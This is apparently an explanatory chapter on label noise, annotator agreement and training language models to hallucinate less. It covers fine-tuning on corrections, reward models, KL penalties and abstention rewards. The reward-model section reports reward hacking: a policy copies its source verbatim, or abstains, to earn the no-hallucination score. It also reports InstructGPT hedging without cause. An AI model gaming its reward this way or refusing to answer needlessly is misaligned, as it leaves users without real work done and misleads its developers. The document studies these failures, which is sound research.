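The rubric probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The second set contained only 113 items from 18 lists, which may have been easier, and the annotators had more practice by then. The plan was also to revise and repeat until kappa passed 0.70, and this procedure will sometimes stop because agreement on one batch is high by chance.

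Clearer rules can also raise agreement by excluding some errors from the definition of hallucination. Gressel and colleagues published the instructions for their automatic scorer, which they say uses the annotators' rubric. Suppose a prompt asked for three paragraphs and the tool reported a request for five. Under these instructions, the mistake counts against the tool on a separate score but isn't a hallucination, because the prompt did set a number of paragraphs. That is reasonable for their purpose, but under a similar rule, "Ada Lorne" wouldn't count as a hallucination in the Harwick Bridge example, since the source does name a designer.

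Bekhouche and colleagues settled their borderline cases with rules that two annotators can follow consistently without letting a false statement through. An Islamic date and the equivalent Gregorian date count as the same answer. If the main answer is right but the evidence given for it is wrong, annotators label the whole response as hallucinated and highlight only the evidence.

### What random errors do to training

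Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of label noise, the share of labels that a careful, informed judge would change. If two annotators each mislabel a fraction e of answers independently, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the answers. Anna and Ben disagreed on 15%, which implies that each was wrong about 8% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their true error rate is higher than 8%, because shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements.

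To see how noise affects training, write a "clean" label as +1 and a "hallucinated" label as −1, and suppose that a fraction e of the labels flips at random. A correct answer then receives +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its average label is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

By the same calculation, a false answer averages −(1 − 2e). At e = 15%, the signal falls to 70% of full strength, and at 50% it disappears.

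If annotators mislabel a random fraction e of answers, they still mark correct answers as clean more often than false ones, as long as e is below 50%. A reward model trained on enough labels with a 15% error rate would give an obviously correct answer an 85% chance of being clean instead of 100%, and an obviously false one 15% instead of zero, but it would still rank them in the right order. Random errors mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs. Detecting a weak pattern takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, or roughly twice as many at 15%.

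The damage is greater when people use individual labels to decide what to change. Suppose 5 sentences in 100 are false and annotators mislabel 15% of sentences, true and false alike. They will correctly mark about 4 of the 5 false sentences as false, but will also mark about 14 of the 95 true ones. More than three-quarters of the sentences an editor rewrote because of these labels would already have been true.

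Majority voting reduces random noise. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the three annotators are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 15%, the majority label is wrong about 6% of the time, and the signal rises from 70% to 88% of full strength. But each majority label costs three times as much as a single label, which often makes it a poor use of money for training. By the formula above, 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,470 perfect ones, while 1,000 majority labels, which cost the same, are worth about 770.

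This comparison assumes that there are plenty more answers to label, which is usually true when a model writes them, and that no single label matters much. It is a poor guide for a test set, where every wrong label distorts the score, or for corrected answers that the model will learn to reproduce.

### Errors that annotators share

Voting works as calculated only if annotators make their mistakes independently, and figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that the mistakes aren't fully independent. After two rounds of training, their annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their errors were independent, two agreeing annotators would be right about 92% of the time on a yes/no question. With the four labels used here, the figure would be about 97% if mistakes were spread evenly, because two wrong answers would seldom match.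 The annotators chose the same wrong label more often than independent errors would produce, probably because some sentences mislead almost everyone.

Voting makes errors like these more common. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 contain an invented reference so convincing that each annotator passes it 80% of the time, and that annotators mislabel only 5% of the other answers. The overall error rate is only 12.5%, but for the invented references the error rate e is 80%, so 1 − 2e is −0.6 and training on these labels would reward the inventions. With three votes per answer, the share of invented references that pass rises to 90%, but a developer who tracked only the overall error rate would see it fall below 10% and think that voting had helped.

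Hosking and colleagues found two biases that crowdworkers share. They missed more factual errors in assertively worded text, and they were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it was paired with the wrong request. The request doesn't affect whether an answer's statements are true, and the annotators' instructions were to judge truth in absolute terms. They may have formed a poor opinion of the whole answer and marked it down on everything. Annotators who secretly consult the same chatbot would also share its errors.

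Chen and colleagues also tested how noisy labels affect training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to detect unfaithful answers, and corrupted 15% of its training labels in different ways. They scored the detector with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses hallucinations or raises false alarms.

| Training labels | F1 on clean test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
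| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Dissenting labels from selected annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels picked at random from all annotators | 0.632 | 68.4% |

Noise lowered F1 by about three points, but the experiment gives little evidence on whether shared errors are worse than random ones. Random flips lowered F1 at least as much as noise that depends on the answer, which the paper's introduction singles out as the harmful kind, though they didn't lower accuracy. The differences are small, the results have no error bars, and the researchers chose each detector's cut-off using the test set. The detector was also weak to begin with. A policy that searches for high-scoring answers could exploit a consistent blind spot, which a detector can't do.

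Errors in test labels can also be hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the test labels at random, the measured F1 of a detector based on a prompted language model fell from 0.694 to 0.609. When they instead used the dissenting labels of selected annotators, it fell only to 0.680. A developer would be more likely to notice the random errors, because they lower the detector's measured score much more.

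### Quality control

Projects try to catch weak annotators before they start. Wu and colleagues used a qualification test in which candidates had to fully annotate five questions with passages and model answers. Chen and colleagues instead trained a pool of 18 annotators and gave them detailed feedback when an audit found systematic mistakes. The 77% accuracy was the result after that training, so later checks are still needed even with screening and feedback.

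Planted checks test whether annotators are still paying attention. Hosking and colleagues occasionally replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for another request. Annotators rated the misplaced answer lower in more than 97% of cases, but the same annotators' agreement on factual errors was only 0.64. The check catches people who click through without reading, but not those who read carefully without verifying. To catch the latter, a project would have to plant the kind of error it wants annotators to find, such as one wrong date in an otherwise good biography. Even this may not expose an annotator who relies on a chatbot, if the chatbot gives the correct date.

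A project can also estimate how reliable its annotators are without knowing the correct answers. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model can start from the majority label for each item and estimate how often each annotator departs from it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Chen and colleagues used it to remove several annotators before labelling the last two-thirds of their data. Only that part used three votes per item, so their kappa of 0.46 apparently measures agreement among the annotators who remained.

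The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label, which is a weakness when they are checking for hallucination. If most of them pass a convincing invented reference, the one who looks it up and marks it as false will seem unreliable. A project that removes annotators for seeming unreliable could lose its best fact-checkers.

In the first part of their data, Chen and colleagues had two people label each sentence. If the two disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. Assuming yes/no labels, independent errors of 15%, and a coin toss to settle any remaining ties, this scheme needs about 2.6 votes per item on average and leaves about 4% of the labels wrong, compared with 6% for three votes on every item. However, it can't catch a mistake that the first two people both make, because nobody else labels the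 sentence when they agree.

Adjudication has the same limit. After measuring agreement, a project usually settles the disputed items and treats the results as correct. Gressel et al. and Abdaljalil et al. had the annotators resolve their differences together. Bekhouche et al. sent each dispute back to the expert for that subject, who had usually written the disputed label. These experts know more than the reviewers, but they may be inclined to defend their first decision.

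Anna and Ben would adjudicate by discussing the 15 answers they split on and leaving the other 85 alone. In the training rounds for TRIVIA+, 11% of the labels that two annotators agreed on were wrong. The only way to find such errors is to recheck a sample of undisputed labels. Hosking and colleagues did this kind of check. They carefully annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error and found that the crowdworkers had underestimated how often the answers were factually wrong.

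## Fine-tuning on corrected and checked text

The simplest way to train on corrections is ordinary SFT on the corrected answers, which needs no reward model.

### What the loss does with a correction

For a request x and a corrected answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize

L(θ) = − Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how improbable the next token of the corrected answer is under the model, given the request and the tokens before it. A term is near zero if the model gave that token a high probability, and grows as the probability falls.

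The corrected answer about the Harwick Bridge has 14 words: "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. Tom Reyes designed it. It has two lanes." Treat each word as one token. Suppose the model still gives "Ada" a 90% probability at the start of the second sentence and "Tom" only 5%, and gives each of the other 13 words 95%. Then "Tom" adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, and the other 13 words together add about 0.67. More than 80% of the loss comes from "Tom", although nobody told the training program which word the annotator had changed.

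The model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes down every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. "Tom", with a probability of 0.05, gets an upward push of 0.95, and "Ada", with a probability of 0.90, gets a downward push of 0.90. The correct words elsewhere get an upward push of only 0.05. The loss directly includes only the correct token's probability, so the false name loses probability only because "Tom" gains some. To penalize the false name directly, a developer has to train on the original and the correction as a pair.

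This is another reason to keep edits minimal. If an annotator rewrote an answer in their own style, each unexpected phrase would add a large term to the loss, and much of the training would go into imitating that style.

### Two experiments with edited text

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) edited Wizard of Wikipedia, an existing set of conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", is supposed to answer from a supplied piece of Wikipedia text. The wizards often ignored the text and chatted about themselves. When asked "Do you surf?", one replied that they loved it. An audit found unsupported statements in 71% of the wizards' replies.

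Ten trained crowdworkers edited 21,447 replies, about 85% of those in the selected conversations. They replaced unsupported information with information from the text, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy. If the text didn't answer the question, they had to say so in the new reply and offer something related. In the edited surfing conversation, the wizard explains that a bot can't surf, then describes the sport. Other workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% faithful.

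The researchers fine-tuned T5, an openly available Google model, on the original conversations and separately on the edited ones. Human raters judged 200 replies from each version. They found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the model trained on the original conversations and 23.2% from the model trained on the edited ones, even though the edited training set was smaller. The second model's replies were also more engaging and more cooperative (3.63 on a four-point scale, up from 2.97). On TopicalChat, a different set of conversations, the model trained on edited replies hallucinated in 41% of cases, compared with 71% for a model trained on TopicalChat itself, but raters found the model trained on edited replies less cooperative.

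Some of this improvement was probably easy to get, because invented personal anecdotes are a recognizable habit that a model can drop without getting any better at reading its source. About 23% of the model's replies were still unfaithful, compared with only about 6% of the edited replies it was trained on, so most of the remaining errors can't have come from copying mistakes in the examples.

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer examples. Two final-year medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home, comparing each with the doctors' short account of the hospital stay. They marked 286 hallucinations, nearly all of them facts that the account didn't support. The doctors could draw on other records and on what they had seen themselves,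 so most of these weren't mistakes on their part.

The team then removed or replaced the marked passages and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on either the original 100 summaries or the cleaned ones. The annotators counted hallucinations in both models' summaries of 20 new cases, shuffled so they couldn't tell which model wrote each one. Fine-tuning on the cleaned summaries lowered the average from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73), so the model hadn't just learned to leave out more facts.

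The test covered only twenty cases, and counts varied so much between summaries that the difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent. The breakdown by type is still consistent with the method working as intended. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, while contradictions of the source, which were rare in the doctors' summaries to begin with, went from 3 to 4.

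The cleaning was also slow. Marking the doctors' summaries and settling disagreements took each annotator 36 hours, or about 43 minutes of combined work per summary, roughly seven times the annotation time per answer in Wu and colleagues' work. GPT-4, with no fine-tuning and no examples, produced only 0.45 hallucinations per summary, so switching to a stronger model would have helped more than cleaning the data did.

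### True answers that the model doesn't know

In both experiments, the model received a source with every request. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model on the corrected bridge answer without the source. The annotator looked up the designer, so "Tom Reyes" is correct. But if the pretraining corpus never mentioned who designed the bridge, the model has learned nothing that favors that name over any other. Training raises the probability of "Tom" anyway, and the model may learn more generally to supply a name whenever a request calls for a designer.

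John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk on truthfulness that fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to answer when it lacks the relevant fact, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. He described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts. Fine-tuning teaches it a function that reads from the graph and produces an answer. If a training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from the graph. If the question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain "Solo", the model learns to answer without the fact. Both examples are correct, and the people who write them usually can't tell whether the graph contains the answer.

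Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know can memorize that answer, which is harmless but of little use for other questions. If the model generalizes instead, the only lesson it can learn is to make something up. He concludes that questions about the world require reinforcement learning, which gives most invented answers a low score.

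The conclusion is too strong because the argument assumes that nobody can find out what the model knows, when a developer can get a fair estimate by asking it. Readers of Goldberg's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so it might add the missing fact, as pretraining would. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than those then trained with RLHF. A third reader replied that this held only for the largest model.

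### What happens when models train on unfamiliar facts

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's guesses come from the unfamiliar part of its training data. They hypothesized that a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar examples but can still lower its loss by learning what those answers tend to look like. It should then make the same blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

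Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. They measured how familiar each question was by the probability the model gave to the correct answer before fine-tuning. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both fine-tuned models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. Although every training answer was correct, the answers to the unfamiliar questions determined how each model guessed.

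In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also damages what a model already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

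The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of facts in it that the model didn't already know. They then measured accuracy on questions about other facts, which the model could answer only from its pretraining. Since the model always gave an answer, every error was a false statement.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorized the whole training set, and the harm to accuracy grew with the share of unknown facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions that the untuned model had answered most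 reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Across all their runs, a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has fitted. Fitting unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set didn't contain. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's explanation, in which the model learns a general habit of answering without grounds.

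A more recent experiment suggests a different cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the damage on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The smallest model's accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. There was no such fall when training included only known facts.

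They then taught models invented facts about invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The city-like names made the models forget facts about real cities, and the damage grew sharply with the number of names. The codes did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. If the models had been learning a habit of bluffing, both kinds should have done similar harm, because the facts were equally unknown. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

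This is good evidence against bluffing as the explanation for lost knowledge, though not quite decisive, since a model could learn to bluff only about codes. It also doesn't address Schulman's main worry, which was about questions whose answers the model never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known before training. Kang and colleagues tested such questions directly and found that the unfamiliar examples did shape the model's guesses. Training on true but unfamiliar answers can apparently both make a model lose knowledge and teach it to bluff.

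### Fitting the examples to the model

The obvious remedy is to choose training answers based on which facts the model can already recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that dropping unknown facts removed most of the damage from long training and did not lower accuracy at the early stopping point. They report that Meta followed this approach when it tuned Llama 3. Keeping only the facts the model always got right would be a mistake, however, because training on them gave 40.5% accuracy, against 43.6% for facts it got right with some prompts and wrong with others.

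Filtering makes annotations less reusable. A correction stays true when the developer moves to a new base model, but the new model may not know the same facts as the old one, so the developer has to repeat the 170 attempts per question. Stopping training early takes less work, but it may be less effective when the training data cover many tasks, because the best stopping point differs between tasks.

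A developer can also keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown. The table shows their results converted to outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Answers to unknown training questions | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
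| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| The true answer | 50 | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, the change removed 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones. That is a net benefit for most uses, and longer training hardly altered the balance. Losing right answers is the reverse of the problem Schulman described, because the model now omits some facts that it could have generated correctly.

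"I don't know" labels have to go on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained one model with this label on all unfamiliar questions, and another with the same number of labels assigned without regard to familiarity. The first model answered familiar questions and abstained more often as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often regardless of familiarity. An annotator who writes "I don't know" whenever a fact seems obscure produces labels somewhere between these two cases, because the facts people find obscure only roughly match the ones a model lacks.

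Long answers are harder because a model usually has only part of the knowledge they require. The ideal training text would include the details the model already has and omit the rest, but Kang and colleagues warn that such text can be expensive to collect. Corrections have an advantage over answers written from scratch because a minimally corrected answer is mostly the model's own text, so only the replaced words can introduce new knowledge. In a biography written from scratch, every detail may be new to the model. If Tom Reyes did not appear in the model's training data, the annotator could delete the sentence about the designer and keep the opening date and the lanes. The result would be less informative than the full correction but safer to train on.

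Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, went further and took the factual examples from the model itself. In a first trial on biographies, they had Llama 2 7B write one set of training texts from memory and another with a search tool. They scored the results with FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into single claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

| Text | FActScore |
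|---|---|
| Written by the untuned model from memory | 39.1 |
| Written by the untuned model with search | 55.4 |
| Written after fine-tuning on the from-memory texts | 37.9 |
| Written after fine-tuning on the search-assisted texts | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning on the more accurate, search-assisted biographies produced a less accurate model than fine-tuning on biographies the model had written from memory. The gap was only about two points, though, and neither fine-tuned model did better than the untuned one. Training on pairs, with the search-assisted biography as the better answer and the from-memory one as the worse, did much more harm and lowered the score to 23.5.

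The full method starts from 3,200 requests with human-written answers. A language model sorts the requests into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For requests that don't call for facts, training uses the human answers. For the factual ones, it uses answers written by the untuned model, which is shown five human answers to similar requests as a guide to form. Lin and colleagues then added a round of preference training on pairs chosen for accuracy. The full method scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than standard training and followed instructions about as well. Because the gain includes the effect of preference training, it doesn't measure the effect of the fine-tuning examples alone.

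FLAME keeps the form of people's answers but discards their facts. It also trains the model to imitate unchecked factual answers, and in the trial well over half the claims in such text lacked support. Annotators could improve on this by deleting false claims from the model's own answers before training. The text would then contain few false claims and little information that is new to the model.

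Kaplan and colleagues offer a way to train a model on new facts with less forgetting of old ones. They first fine-tune the model briefly on facts it already knows and save a copy. They then train on the full data, adding a penalty to the loss when the model's next-token probabilities drift from the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. When they trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the penalty and 7.4 without it, and the penalty did not reduce the quality of the answers. These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They also concern only forgetting, so a developer who uses the penalty may still need "I don't know" examples to discourage guessing.

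### Why a source makes the problem smaller

Goldberg limits his argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. When the request includes a source, the annotator can see the facts that the answer should rest on. If the source names Tom Reyes, training on the corrected bridge answer makes the model more likely to copy the designer's name from the text, which also works for bridges it has never encountered. If the source doesn't name a designer, the annotator can write that in the answer. The FaithDial workers did this often. A model trained on their edits handled 83% of unanswerable questions appropriately, compared with 33% for one trained on the original conversations, although the two models also differed in training method.

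The doctors' summaries had a version of the "Solo" problem, because they included true facts that the doctors had learned elsewhere and that weren't in the account the model received. Training on these summaries taught the model to add conditions that the account didn't mention. Hegselmann and colleagues could remove these facts by comparing each summary with its account, without testing what Llama 2 knew, and the cleaned summaries would work equally well for training a different model.

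Even when a model is given a source, some of its answer may come from memory. A patient summary has to explain medical terms in everyday language, and the annotators' rules allowed general medical knowledge that wasn't in the account. A cleaned summary can therefore include an accurate explanation of a rare disease that the model knows nothing about. The explanation can pass the annotators' check, but training on it could still teach the model to explain diseases it doesn't know.

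## Reward models that score whole answers

Unlike fine-tuning on corrections, training with a reward model can penalize a false answer directly. This helps only if the reward model gives false answers lower scores than true ones, which depends on what the annotators could check and what the developer asked them to judge.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The reward model has to turn thousands of choices between two answers into a number for each answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

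P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the chosen answer and r_l that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart more strongly.

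Suppose many annotators compare the bridge answer that names Tom Reyes with the one that names Ada Lorne, and 95% choose Reyes. The best-fitting lead in score for the Reyes answer is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If most annotators skip the source and only 60% choose Reyes, the lead shrinks to 0.4. A true answer's lead over a false one therefore reflects how reliably people notice the error, not how much harm it could do.

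Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this loss to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The training set covered 33,000 requests. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they had to process each ranking as a unit.

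In a test of generalization, such reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators, where chance is 50%. The annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can do. At that rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match only 73% to 84% of individual choices. The low end applies if the disagreements are concentrated in a few pairs of answers, and the high end if they are spread evenly over all pairs.

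### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The next step is to train the policy to score well without letting it drift too far from the model it started from. Formally, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy π generates for requests x. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers from π₀ or similar models, and its scores become less reliable for text unlike that training data.

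If the policy could assign any probabilities at all, the best choice would have a simple form, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

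Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a false one with a starting probability of 0.6 and a true one with a starting probability of 0.4. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The false answer's factor is e⁰ = 1, so its weight stays at 0.6. The true answer's factor is e² ≈ 7.39, so its weight rises to 2.96. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 3.56, gives the true answer a probability of about 0.83.

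The probability of the true answer stops at 0.83 because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. A probability of 1 would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.54. At 0.83, the penalty is only 0.20 and the total is 0.63.

A smaller β makes the policy follow the reward more closely, which is good only if the reward is right. The table shows the same calculation for three values of β, first with the original rewards and then with them swapped, as if annotators had preferred the false answer.

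| β | True answer ends at, correct reward | True answer ends at, swapped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The formula also explains why rewards do little for facts that the model never learned. Suppose the policy spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the probability of the right date rises from 0.3% to 2%. A smaller β would raise it further, but only for that one person, and only if the reward model can identify the right date. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, similarly says that the whole method mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it uses less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

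Nobody can add up the weights of every possible answer, so developers approximate the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them, and changes the policy in small steps. This stage used 31,000 requests and no new human labels. It also made the model worse at some unrelated tasks, such as reading comprehension. A larger β didn't fully reverse the decline and reduced the reward considerably. The researchers got better results by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text.

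A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy gives the true answer with probability 0.4 and the reward model always ranks it first, best-of-n with four samples returns the true answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The policy then has to generate four answers for each one the user sees.

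### A reward made from yes/no labels

A reward model can also learn from yes/no hallucination labels instead of preferences. Liu and colleagues trained one this way for a task in which a model must turn a list of arguments for and against a contested policy into prose without adding anything. Annotators gave each text a 1 if it contained no hallucination and a 0 if it did, and a paid outside group checked the quality of the labels.

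The labelled set was small, although the reward model was a version of PaLM 2, then one of Google's main models. The paper gives the total as 1,888 examples, but its training, validation and evaluation sets contain 723, 242 and 223, which add up to 1,188. One of the figures is probably a misprint. Either total is a small fraction of the number of rankings used for InstructGPT.

The reward model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.986 on the evaluation set, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen clean text above a randomly chosen hallucinated one 98.6% of the time. This is far higher than the roughly 70% for preferences, but the task was much easier. The model's input included the source, the question was always the same, and the training set had many examples of both clean and hallucinated texts (388 of the 723 contained hallucinations).

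The researchers then ran RLHF with a β of 0.1 on only 91 requests, 60 of them for training. To see what other values of β would have done, they used a shortcut that avoids retraining. At each token, the program blends the raw scores of the two models,

λ × (trained model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (starting model's scores)

which approximates a policy trained with a penalty of β/λ. At λ = 0 the result is the starting model, at λ = 1 the trained one, and above 1 it extrapolates to a weaker penalty.

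One list contained two arguments about letting people clear student debt through bankruptcy. With λ near zero, the model added that student debt especially burdens low-income borrowers, which neither argument mentioned. At λ = 2, it kept to the two arguments and still wrote normal prose. At λ = 5, it copied both arguments word for word, with stray fragments of text between them.

The copying is reward hacking, which means gaining a higher reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. A verbatim copy contains no hallucination, so it should be scored 1 under the annotators' rule, even though the user asked for a rewrite. Liu and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose with a toy reward that depended only on whether a summary's length fell within a fixed range. As the policy got better at hitting the range, the quality of its summaries fell. They present the student-debt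 texts as an illustration and don't report how often each setting hallucinated, so the experiment is evidence that such a reward can work and can be hacked, but it provides little evidence of how much the reward helps.

### When abstaining earns more than guessing

A policy can also easily exploit a pure hallucination label by abstaining. "I don't know" contains no false statement, so it always earns the same 1 as a correct answer. If the policy has any doubt about its answer, abstaining gives it a higher expected reward. To get useful answers, a developer has to reward a correct answer more than an abstention.

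Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −c, and an abstention 0. If the policy's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the reward always favors guessing, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. The policy might learn the right answer to a training question from the reward, so the threshold matters for what it learns to do on new questions about which it is equally unsure.

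Under this scoring, any penalty c above 0.04 would move gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of the older o4-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. At c = 1, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Each model would have scored better by abstaining on every question. The two models differ in much more than their rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from penalizing errors.

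In preference RLHF nobody chooses c. The annotators set it without knowing, through how they rank abstentions against right and wrong answers. In terms of the scores that the reward model learns, answering pays if

p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know", but only 60% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, because the rest believe the wrong answer or value the attempt. The Bradley–Terry reward gaps are then 2.9 and 0.4, so the policy earns more reward on average by answering whenever it has more than a 12% chance of being right. If most annotators prefer the wrong answer to "I don't know", the reward favours guessing however unsure the policy is.

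Annotators who miss errors lower the bar for answering, even when the developer has set the penalty explicitly. If c = 1 and annotators approve 30% of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the bar falls from 50% to 29%.

Training with a reward model can also make a language model too cautious, or cautious about the wrong questions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged without good reason. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to annotators to reward "epistemic humility". The reward model seems to have learned to give cautious wording high scores without learning when caution is justified.

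### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 and with fine-tuning alone

The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination is that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers to tasks with a source, such as summarizing a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT was trained with SFT on about 13,000 requests and then with RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects. OpenAI's announcement also gives figures for the model after SFT but before RLHF, combined over three model sizes.

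| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | SFT and RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on tasks with a source | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

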